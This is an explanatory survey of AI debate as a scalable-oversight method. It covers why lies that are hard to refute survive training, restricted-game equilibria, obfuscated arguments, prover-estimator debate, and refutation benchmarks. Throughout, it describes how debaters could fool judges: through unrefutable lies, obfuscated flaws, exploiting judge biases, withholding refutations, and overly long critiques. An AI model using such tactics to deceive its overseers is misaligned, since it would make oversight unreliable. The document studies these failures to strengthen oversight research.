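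This is a serious objection, so ρ for the base model isn't enough to settle the matter. But it holds only if the critic's skills carry over, and practice at spotting arithmetic slips may not help a critic notice that a program fails on very long lists. Timing also matters, because if the proposer abandons the easy lies before the critic has learned much from them, the critic loses its practice material while the hard lies remain.

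It may also seem odd that a model could tell a lie it can't refute, since the same weights play both debaters. A model that planted an error in a proof should be able to locate the error. Irving and colleagues suggested making this more reliable by giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while producing a statement. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute."

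A critic may know that the proposer's claim is false but be unable to show the judge why, just as most people watching a magic trick know that the magician didn't really saw anyone in half but can't explain how the trick works. Many lies in a debate will also be unintentional. Bentley believed his program was correct, and if he had been asked to attack it, he would have found nothing in his own thoughts to expose.

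### The proposer needs only one lie

The proposer can choose from all the lies it can sample, while the critic has to answer whichever one the proposer picks. Suppose each lie independently has a 5% chance of being one whose refutation the critic can't find. With ten lies available on a question, the chance that there is at least one such lie is 40%. With a hundred, it is 99.4%. So even if the critic can refute 95% of all lies, the proposer may have one it can't refute on almost every question.

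The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation, because one statement can refute many lies. If the judge can follow a correct solution to a mathematics problem, that solution refutes every wrong answer, so the number of possible lies hardly matters. The number matters more when the judge can't follow the correct solution, or when the dispute is about the steps of a long argument, because the critic then has to find the proposer's particular error.

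The proposer doesn't need to know which lies are hard to refute, since training can select them. Suppose 100 lies are equally likely, and ρ is 5% for 95 of them and 1 in 100,000 for the other five. Training samples 64 replies to each lie, and the judge gives each reply a reward of 1 if it refutes the lie and 0 otherwise.

For an easy lie, at least one of the critic's 64 replies contains a refutation 96% of the time, and about three do on average. Training makes these refutations more likely, so the lie loses more debates and the proposer learns to avoid it. For a hard lie, the chance that any of the 64 replies contains a refutation is 0.06%. All 64 almost always earn zero, so the critic learns nothing from them and the proposer is still rewarded for the lie.

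For simplicity, suppose that training eliminates a lie as soon as one refutation appears and that nothing the critic learns carries over to other lies. The expected numbers are then:

| | Easy lies left | Hard lies left | Hard lies as share of the total | Average refutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 5 | 5% | 4.75% |
| After 64 replies to each | 3.6 | 5.0 | 58% | 2.1% |
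| After 128 replies | 0.13 | 5.0 | 97% | 0.13% |
| After 192 replies | 0.005 | 5.0 | 99.9% | 0.006% |

The number of lies falls by about 95%, but the remaining ones are those that the critic is worst at answering. The same thing happens without dividing lies into two kinds. If refutation rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only one lie in 65 goes unrefuted through 64 replies, and these surviving lies have an average refutation rate of 1.5%, compared with 50% for all lies. Debate would work well in that case because so few lies would remain. The five hard lies in the table are dangerous because their refutation rate is so low that the budgeted replies are unlikely to include a refutation.

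In practice, judges don't give every unsuccessful reply exactly zero. One vague criticism may sound better than another, and training will then reward the better-sounding one. From a group of replies without a refutation, the critic therefore learns what impresses the judge.

Foster and colleagues define their coverage coefficient by the worst prompt, but their prompts come from a fixed distribution, so bad ones might be rare. In a debate, the critic's prompt includes the proposer's statement. If the ideal critic always refutes the lie, its coverage coefficient on that prompt is about 1/ρ, or 100,000 for a hard lie. The proposer gets more reward on these prompts, so training makes them more common.

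### An equilibrium among sampled statements

The full debate game includes every statement that the debaters could possibly make. A restricted game contains only their sampleable statements. Let J(x, y) be the probability that the judge sides with the proposer after statement x and reply y. With optimal play in the full game, the proposer wins with probability

V = maxₓ min_y J(x, y)

where x and y range over all statements. The restricted game has the same formula, except that x must be a statement the proposer can sample and y a reply to x that the critic can sample. Taking replies away from the critic can only help the proposer, and taking statements away from the proposer can only hurt it. The restriction therefore doesn't always favour lying. The most effective lie may itself be too rare for the proposer to sample.

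Suppose the proposer can sample a true answer, an easy lie and a hard lie, and that it wins at these rates:

| Proposer's statement | Against the best reply the critic can sample | Against the best reply that exists |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 70% | 70% |
| Easy lie | 10% | 10% |
| Hard lie | 80% | 5% |

The proposer does best by telling the truth in the full game, but by telling the hard lie in the restricted game. That lie and the critic's best sampleable reply form an equilibrium of the restricted game, because neither side can gain by switching to anything else it can sample. Training may remain there indefinitely, even though one unsampled refutation would reduce the lie's win rate from 80% to 5%.

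The honesty argument from the 2018 paper holds in the restricted game only if, for every lie the model can sample that could compete with the truth, it can also sample a refutation. This is a much stronger requirement than the existence of a refutation, and it can fail for one lie even if it holds for thousands of others.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post about a form of debate in which either side can add counterpoints or concede, shows how much an honest equilibrium can depend on the opponent finding refutations. In the post's example, the judge announces a leader after each new argument, and the leader gains one point while the other side loses two. Honest play is an equilibrium because a false counterpoint would immediately lose to a true one. But suppose the opponent finds the true counterpoint only with probability q. A debater who makes the false counterpoint and concedes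 if caught has an expected score of 1 − 2q, compared with zero for conceding at once. Lying therefore scores better on average whenever q is below one half. For a hard lie, where q is at most 1 in 100,000, the expected score is almost one point.

Arcadia Alignment has built restricted games explicitly, as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions from a model and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. They then calculated the results if the proposer chose the best of several solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of several critiques. Choosing from more of these samples makes the highest-scoring solutions and critiques more likely to be selected, but never adds new ones. If a solution's flaw has a refutation rate of 5%, the 50 critiques have a 92% chance of including a refutation. If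 the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.05%. The researchers note that their method can't capture learning that carries over from one question to another, which is where real training could do better.

Game theorists deliberately use restricted games in a method called double oracle. A game such as poker may have far too many strategies to list, so the algorithm starts with a few strategies for each player and solves that small game. For each player, a procedure called an oracle then searches the full game for the best response to the opponent's strategy in that solution. If either oracle finds an improvement, the algorithm adds the new strategy and solves the enlarged game. It repeats this until neither oracle can find an improvement, at which point the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game, the algorithm always reaches this point, often after adding only a small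 fraction of the strategies.

The guarantee comes entirely from the oracles, because each one searches all possible strategies. In debate training, shifting probability towards winning statements corresponds to solving the small game, but the only substitute for an oracle is sampling from the model itself. If 64 sampled replies fail to improve on the critic's current play, this shows that any better reply is uncommon, but one may still exist.

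Game theorists measure the remaining gap by exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to the best response in the full game. In the example above, exploitability is zero when calculated within the restricted game, but in the full game the critic could gain 75 percentage points by switching to the refutation, which would cut the lie's win rate from 80% to 5%.

### Why steady win rates don't help

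In symmetric self-play, two copies of the same model each win half their debates on average, whether they are both honest or both dishonest. A proposer–critic game gives more information because the proposer's win rate can change, but that win rate is still ambiguous. If the proposer wins 80% of debates month after month, its answers may be true, or they may be false and no critic has sampled the refutations. The win rate and the transcripts would be the same in either case.

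The selection effect makes this worse, because training that leaves only lies that are hard to refute looks like training that produces honesty. In both cases, a developer watching the critic would see it find real flaws at first, then fewer, and finally almost none. In the 100-lie example, the average refutation rate falls from 4.75% to 0.006%.

Buhl and colleagues separate these possibilities in their safety case. They first ask for evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, such as diminishing returns from further training and outputs that seem roughly reasonable. An equilibrium built on a hard lie could pass both checks. They then require a separate argument that the local equilibrium is close to a global one, in which neither debater could do much better with any policy. This could fail if, for example, gradient descent gets stuck before reaching the global equilibrium,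 and they say they have no good evidence against that. They guess that exploration hacking is the more important danger, but call this mostly a hunch.

One of their proposed tests for exploration hacking would also help with the asymmetry. The developer freezes the proposer and continues to train the critic against it. If the proposer's reward then drops sharply, the critic has found a weakness that the original training missed. (It may have found a weakness in the judge instead, so someone still has to read the new critiques.)

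If the reward doesn't drop, the strength of that evidence depends on how many replies the critic sampled. A million further replies to the same lie would almost certainly include a refutation with a rate of 1 in 100,000, but would have only a 0.1% chance of including one with a rate of 1 in a billion. The test can therefore show that an equilibrium was only local, but not that it is global. The result also applies only to the proposer that was tested. If training resumes, the proposer may move to another lie, and the developer has to repeat the search.

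A developer can resolve the ambiguity by using questions with known answers and counting how often the winning answer is false. Kenton and colleagues saw the judge's reward rise while accuracy fell in their experiments with a single player and no critic. They could detect this because their mathematics problems came with reference answers. Debate is meant for questions without such answers, so a developer would have to assume that the model behaves similarly on both kinds of question.

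### What a missing refutation does to the reward

A missing refutation removes the penalty for a lie, but it doesn't favor the lie over the truth. Suppose the base model gives the true answer half the time and each of the 100 lies 0.5% of the time. After training eliminates the 95 easy lies, the true answer and the five hard lies remain in a ratio of 50 to 2.5. If the judge accepts the hard lies as often as the true answer, the reward doesn't change that ratio. Debate training has then raised the proposer's rate of true answers from 50% to about 95%, even though the critic never learned to answer the hard lies.

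Whether a remaining error rate of 5% is acceptable depends on what the system does. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to settings where a small number of wrong answers can't cause unacceptable harm, and they assume that each error is as damaging as it could be. That caution fits the asymmetry, because the remaining errors are the ones that a capable critic failed to expose rather than a random sample.

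A small bias in the judge can determine whether training makes hard lies dominant or nearly eliminates them. With the KL penalty from the previous section, the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.02, if the judge sides with the proposer 80% of the time on hard lies and 70% of the time on true answers, the hard lies' combined share rises from 4.8% to 88%. If the judge favours the truth by the same margin, their share falls to 0.03%. The critic has no refutation in either case, so the difference comes entirely from how convincing the judge finds an unrefuted lie.

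The truth may have an advantage here because a lie has to fit with everything else the judge knows, and the liar may need further lies to defend it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is to a judge who can't see it. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might say that it is a blade of grass next to a dog. The honest player can then ask why there is no green above or below it. They played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. Each question gives the honest player another chance to expose the lie, possibly through a flaw that is easier to find than the original one.

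But the proposer can choose the most plausible of its hard lies, while the truth may be surprising or difficult to explain. The judge's biases may add to the lie's advantage. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

A judge also doesn't have to believe a claim just because nobody has refuted it. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding debaters who admit ignorance, if they can justify it. An honest critic without a refutation could then argue that the proposer hasn't established its claim. If no justification were required, a debater could avoid losing on any question by saying that nobody can know the answer. But the requirement means the critic needs a convincing argument for doubt, which it may be unable to sample.

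The judge also can't simply trust a critic who says there is a flaw somewhere. *Debate update*, a post on obfuscated arguments, describes a dishonest debater who claims that a long argument contains enough flaws to invalidate it but can't say where they are. An honest critic facing a hard lie would say much the same. If the judge believes such claims, critics can use them against true answers, but if it doesn't, debaters aren't penalized for hard lies.

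A critic can also beat a hard lie without refuting it, by persuading the judge with a bad argument. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased towards verbose ones. Such a critic punishes true answers as well as hard lies, so the proposer has little to gain by switching from hard lies to true answers.

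## Five reasons a lie can go unanswered

Some false claims about programs are easy to refute. In the slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a debater claims to have a program that reverses Bitcoin's hash function, which is easy to compute but which nobody knows how to reverse. The opponent supplies a file of test inputs, and the program fails when the judge runs it on them. The opponent needed no luck or insight to choose these inputs, because almost any would have worked.

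Other lies survive, and a refutation too rare to sample is only one possible cause. Suppose the proposer says "This program is correct" about a program that isn't. The critic could fail to win for five reasons:

1. No refutation exists that the judge could follow. The program predicts whether bridge designs will stand, and it approves one that would fall. The only proof is a simulation with millions of steps, which the judge can neither run nor read. More samples, more computation and hints make no difference, but a judge who can run the simulation accepts the objection.
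2. A refutation exists, but no feasible computation finds it. The program should reject every 256-bit password, but one password opens it. It hashes each input and compares the result with a stored value, so nobody can tell from the code whether any password gives that value. Finding the password could take 2²⁵⁶ guesses. Extra samples, computation and general hints all fail, yet the judge accepts the password as soon as someone who knows it supplies it.
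3. The critic could feasibly find the refutation, but the base model almost never samples it. The program is Bentley's binary search, in the years before anyone had written about its bug. Enough extra samples would include the failing case, and a hint such as "consider very long lists" makes it common straight away.
4. The critic samples the right objection, but the judge doesn't credit it. The critic reports that the search fails on a list of 1.5 billion entries, and the judge dismisses this as unrealistic. An expert finds the objection among the critic's existing replies, and a better judge awards it the win without any new samples.
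5. The critic could produce the refutation but withholds it, which a developer might suspect if the same model readily finds similar flaws in other settings.

A developer who planted the flaw can start by showing the judge the refutation. If the judge rejects it, the problem is with the judge. A clearer explanation may then convince the judge, as with the long list, or it may be that no explanation would, as with the bridge.

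If the judge accepts the refutation, the developer still has to find out why the critic didn't supply it. More samples can't settle this, because a refutation that never appears may just be very rare. Giving the critic hints provides better evidence. Suppose the developer has 1,000 general hints, written without knowledge of the bug, and the critic finds the bug half the time when given the right one. A critic given a random hint from the list would then succeed at least once in 2,000 replies on average, so it could have found the refutation without anyone knowing the bug in advance. A list of general hints wouldn't help the critic find the password.

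A critic sometimes fails to refute a lie only because it has too little computation per reply. For example, it might find a bug when it can trace the program through 10,000 steps, but not when it has to answer in a paragraph.

### How obfuscated arguments hide a flaw

A liar can also make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano saw this happen when they tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They report in *Debate update* that they found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as changing the meaning of an ambiguous word halfway through a debate, but none for these obfuscated arguments.

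An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are flawed. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A liar who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and assert that neither range contains one. The critic knows that at least one assertion is false, but not which. If it always knew, it could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand steps, which would break encryption based on numbers like this one.

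Barnes and Christiano don't expect this lie to work. The honest side might convince the judge that a flaw in its own proof would be easy to find, but a factor would be hard to find. They worry more about arguments that look like ordinary reasoning and that a liar can build with a general method.

In the version for formal logic, the proposer defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that neither side can settle and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. With suitable further statements, the proposer can split each assertion into two in the same way, and still only one of the resulting assertions is false. Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million assertions. The proposer only has to write out the twenty pairs on the branch under discussion, but a critic that can only guess has about a one-in-a-million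 chance of reaching the false one.

Shared weights help little with obfuscated arguments. A critic that has learned to try very long lists can do so with every program. If it finds the flaw in an obfuscated argument by luck, it earns a reward, but knowing where that flaw was doesn't help it find the next one, whose position depends on a different set of unsettled statements.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. This is suggestive, but they hadn't tested it thoroughly. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had done so systematically.

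Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with when honest arguments are long, and two of the team's honest arguments had already reached about 30 statements each with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single statement, which the team thought was probably too much to ask. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

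### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on arguments that the debaters can write out and search in full. A later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, describes a basic protocol in which the proposer writes out its whole argument, the critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A debater proposing a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

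The honest critic repeats the computation, compares each step with the proposer's, and reports the first difference. If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

These guarantees need an argument whose every step a person could judge, and debaters that can accurately predict those judgements. If human judgements are noisy, changing the probability of each judgement by at most δ must also change the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, where K is a modest constant. Otherwise, tiny errors could add up over a long computation. When this condition is also met, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeated debates can raise this figure.

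Even a fixed number of human judgements can be large. With K = 1, the constants in the 2023 version of the protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step, although a more careful proof might show that far fewer are enough.

Even if an honest critic needs only a limited amount of computation, a trained model may rarely do that computation correctly. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the only error is near the end. The critic always recognises a real error, but it also objects to 0.1% of correct steps. It then reaches the error without a false alarm in only about one attempt in 22,000. If it independently rechecked every step that looked wrong, its success rate would rise to about 99%. Both strategies take little computation, but training can reward rechecking only if the model sometimes tries it.

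Writing out the whole argument may also be impractical. A model might use shortcuts to solve a problem in 1,000 steps when a human-checkable solution takes a million. The proposer could write out its 1,000 steps and expand only the one the critic disputes. If that step expands into 1,000 smaller ones, the debate covers about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

This brings obfuscated arguments back. The proposer can fill its 1,000 steps with answers to questions that neither side can settle, and make one of the answers wrong. The critic may then have to expand every step to find the error. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the critic set related problems that it has built so that it knows the answers. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask the proposer for a factor. If the proposer failed, that would show it couldn't know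 whether a range contains a factor. This method works for only some kinds of problem.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of an error, and it gains more when the error is larger.

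Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can rate each subclaim 90% likely to be true while still predicting that one of the ten is false, so it doesn't have to accept the main claim. The prover will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little from the lie even though nobody has refuted it.

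In code review, an estimator can likewise doubt a tangled function without finding its bug. The prover then has to supply enough tests to show that the program is probably correct, even if no single test is conclusive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover earns at least a certain reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. Second, for every prover that often gives wrong answers, there is an estimator, using comparable computation, that keeps the prover's average reward below that level. The second guarantee doesn't require stability.

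Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument has stability factor s if the conclusion changes with probability at most sε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so s is 4. In a proof with 20 essential steps, s is 20, because one error placed at random affects each step only 5% of the time but always breaks the proof.

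A prover with an unstable argument may lose even if its answer is true, because the protocol can't tell true answers from false ones when they rest on such arguments. Long mathematical proofs are therefore a poor fit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software. They also had to change the definition of stability, and their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

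Prover–estimator debate does reduce the number of debates that training needs. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, an opponent that chooses subclaims at random will find a single flaw once in 10,000 debates. If s is 4, the protocol gives a useful training signal after on the order of 4⁴, or 256, debates. But the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

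In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a method with no opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Their main protocols apply to computations that give the same answer even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If errors in 1% of the judgements can't change the answer, a liar has to falsify more than 1% of them. Checking 300 judgements at random then has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one, without anyone having to sample a refutation. But the method requires a precisely specified computation, so that the prover can prove how the judgements lead to the answer. The main protocols also can't handle an answer that one wrong judgement could change.

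### Whether training finds the estimator

The proof for prover–estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. It constructs the estimator with a form of gradient descent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run", because each step requires the true answers.

Training an estimator does avoid one difficulty of training a critic. A model may almost never produce the text of a refutation, but any model can produce the answer "90%". The estimator has to learn when that answer is appropriate, and every debate gives it some feedback. The prover has the harder search, since it has to sample a stable argument for a true answer before training can reward it. If it never does, the protocol loses a true answer, but a good estimator can still prevent lies from being rewarded.

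Guan and Hou (2026) trained both players in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, appeared at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as judges in place of a human.

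The estimator trained on the judge's verdicts every iteration, and its loss was the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover trained by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, so it had at most about 20 rounds of training in the main run, which lasted up to 100 iterations.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also changed little from its starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter version trained for only 120 iterations, which took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

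Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but their results don't establish this. They write that the players converged to degenerate strategies, but the prover hardly moved from its starting point, so it hadn't converged. Small models, shallow debates, noisy verdicts and too little training could each explain the outcome, and Guan and Hou list most of these as limitations. They also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws or report how often the trained system chose the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

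The incoherent subclaims suggest that the provers rarely sampled an argument worth rewarding, but Guan and Hou didn't count how often they sampled one. They propose first making the judge's verdicts more reliable, then collecting arguments from the untrained model and measuring how coherent they are before reinforcement learning begins.

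## How often models produce convincing errors and how often they refute them

To beat a false answer, a critic has to notice that something is wrong, locate the flaw, and state it in a way the judge accepts. For example, a reader of Bentley's binary search might distrust the midpoint line but not find a list that breaks it, or find one but fail to persuade a judge who thinks nobody has lists that long. Studies of models not trained to debate measure these abilities separately, and they suggest that models notice errors far more often than they can prove them.

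### Breaking wrong programs

Codeforces runs programming contests in which participants can earn points by "hacking" each other's programs, which means finding an input that makes them fail. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the Codeforces archive to build REFUTE, a benchmark that tests whether models can find such inputs.

They started with 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They dropped the easiest ones, along with any that allowed several correct outputs or needed an interactive grader. For each remaining problem, they picked one submission that gave a wrong answer. They preferred submissions that had passed every official test before someone found an input that broke them, then mainly those that had passed many tests. They then removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute and 21 that had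 a planted bug. The remaining 324 programs had passed a median of 17 tests before failing.

The model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes code that prints an input. A script checks whether this input obeys the problem's rules. If it does, the benchmark runs both the wrong program and a correct one on it, and the model succeeds if their outputs differ.

| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Programs refuted | Refuted when shown a correct program |
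|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

The share of problems solved is approximate because Sinha and colleagues estimated it from published contest ratings rather than by running the models on these problems. For o3-mini and R1, the two reasoning models in the table, the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

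Showing o3-mini a correct program gave it only about two more successes out of 324, and R1 did slightly worse when shown one. A critic that has the correct program must still find an input on which it differs from the wrong one, and the two may agree on almost every input. When Sinha and colleagues also let models write a randomised search that compared the two programs, the best result was 15.1%, from DeepSeek-V3.

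These rates understate how often models can refute ordinary errors, because Sinha and colleagues chose programs that were hard to break. If o3-mini could break all 58 programs they removed after random testing, its success rate over both groups would be about 23%. The selection is realistic for debate training, though, because training also removes the lies that are easiest to refute. R1 and o3-mini succeeded only about 4% of the time on programs that had passed every official test before a person hacked them.

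An average rate doesn't show how much extra sampling would help. If o3-mini had an 8.6% chance of breaking each program on every attempt, 64 attempts would have a 99.7% chance of breaking any given program. If it could always break 8.6% of the programs and never the rest, 64 attempts would break no more programs than one attempt. Its actual performance is somewhere between these two cases. When o3-mini used random search, it broke a further 6% of the programs, none of which it had broken by other methods.

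The critic in REFUTE also has an unusually good judge, because the benchmark checks outputs against a correct program. A debate judge who sees the faulty program print 41 has to work out that the answer should have been 42, so an input that counts as a success in REFUTE may not be a refutation in a debate.

### Whether the gap has closed

The models that Sinha and colleagues tested are now far behind the best available, so the study's percentages don't describe current critics. Later work suggests that finding the failing input is still the hard part.

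*VIBEPASS* (2026) tested how well 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, write tests that expose bugs in programs. In one setting the model first had to decide whether the program had a bug, and in the other the researchers told it that there was one. For programs that a model had correctly judged faulty, being told about the bug improved the tests of only six models. Finding an input that triggers the bug was harder for the models than suspecting that a bug exists.

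Some benchmarks can't tell a critic that finds flaws from one that objects to everything. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,525 faulty submissions from UOJ, another online judge, of which 1,046 had passed the standard tests before someone found an input that broke them. A model that called every program wrong would score perfectly on these verdicts without finding any counterexamples. The researchers therefore built a second benchmark of 900 programs, both correct and faulty, written by models and people.

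Training can make a model reject true claims. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, collected 4,707 false mathematical conjectures, each with a program that checks proposed counterexamples. They describe a "falsification gap", in which models often prove a theorem but can't disprove a closely related false one. When they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on counterexamples, its recognition of true theorems fell from 27% to zero, although reinforcement learning later raised it to 66%. A critic that rejects every claim will catch every false one, but its objections don't help a judge tell which claims are false.

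Other results are more favourable, but they don't show how often a critic would refute a new lie. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes inputs to break submissions that had passed weaker tests. Expert programmers checked 600 of its breaking inputs and found all of them valid. This shows that the agent's refutations are reliable when it finds them, but the sample contains only successes, so it doesn't measure how often the agent fails to find one. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) turned four textbooks of mathematical counterexamples into 1,058 formal problems, and its fine-tuned model solved more of them than general-purpose models did with one, four or nine attempts. But people have written more about textbook counterexamples than about most other refutations, so a model is unusually likely to have seen them in training.

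It is unclear how far the gap has narrowed, because these benchmarks use different programs, theorems and models from REFUTE. None of this evidence shows that it has closed.

### Whether models' errors are ones they can't refute

The chance that a lie goes unrefuted also depends on which false statements a model tends to produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect a base model's false statements to its ability to classify statements as true or false. If a model's false statements are mainly ones it can't recognise as false, the asymmetry between lies and refutations would exist before debate training begins.

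Kalai and colleagues divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They test a classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements from the training data and errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The classifier is the base model's own probability function. It labels a statement x valid if π₀(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. If m is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong, then

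error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the base model generates a statement in E. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the model's probability and the training data's probability for the statements that the classifier labels valid. When there are many more errors than valid statements and δ is small, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

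A model can state falsehoods almost all the time even when its classifier rejects every one of them, so the bound doesn't imply that a model states mainly the falsehoods it can't recognise. Suppose a model has to name someone's birthday and, with no information about it, gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability falls just below it. The classifier therefore correctly labels all 364 wrong dates as errors, and its only mistake is to label the true date as an error too. The true date makes up half the statements in the test mixture, so m is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

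Unlike a critic in a debate, the classifier doesn't reason about the statement or explain a flaw, and Kalai and colleagues measure its mistakes on random errors instead of the ones the model makes. The bound is also weaker for trained models. Base models are usually well calibrated, but reinforcement learning can make δ large.

Whether a model can refute its own errors depends on what caused them. Some errors come from missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A critic with the same gap in knowledge can't offer the obvious refutation, the true date. It may still notice that the proposer is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. The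 disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but a judge can't tell from it which dates are wrong.

Other errors are easy to refute. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. A critic with enough room to write out the letters could do the same, and any judge could check the count. Models also repeat popular misconceptions from their training data, but the same data probably contain many articles that debunk them.

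A model usually can't refute its own errors about obscure facts, though it can often refute its careless slips. Debate training would favour the errors the model can't refute, for the reasons given earlier, even if they start out as a minority.

Ordinary training also encourages confident guesses. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

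### When a critic's opinion helps a judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues measured how often strong models give wrong answers and how often a weaker judge accepts those answers. They did no training, and tested the models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic of equal strength said whether it agreed and why. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

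The proposers solved 60–74% of the problems and got the other 26–40% wrong. The same models were better at judging solutions, and judged 76–91% of them correctly. A critic can reach the right verdict without knowing what input would break the program, so this does not necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that refuting was harder than solving.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. The critic classified answers better than the judge only in those three. The judges in those three pairings checked the critic's claims, while the judges in the other two tended to summarise what the critic had said. One of the judges in those two pairings, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that reviewers examined when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With only five pairings,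 Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives enough detail to work out how many errors got past one judge. On programming problems, with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as debater and a 35-billion-parameter one as judge, the judge accepted about 62% of wrong programs under consultancy and about 33% with a critic. Accepted wrong programs fell from roughly 16% to 9% of all answers, so the critic prevented almost half of the convincing errors with one attempt per program.

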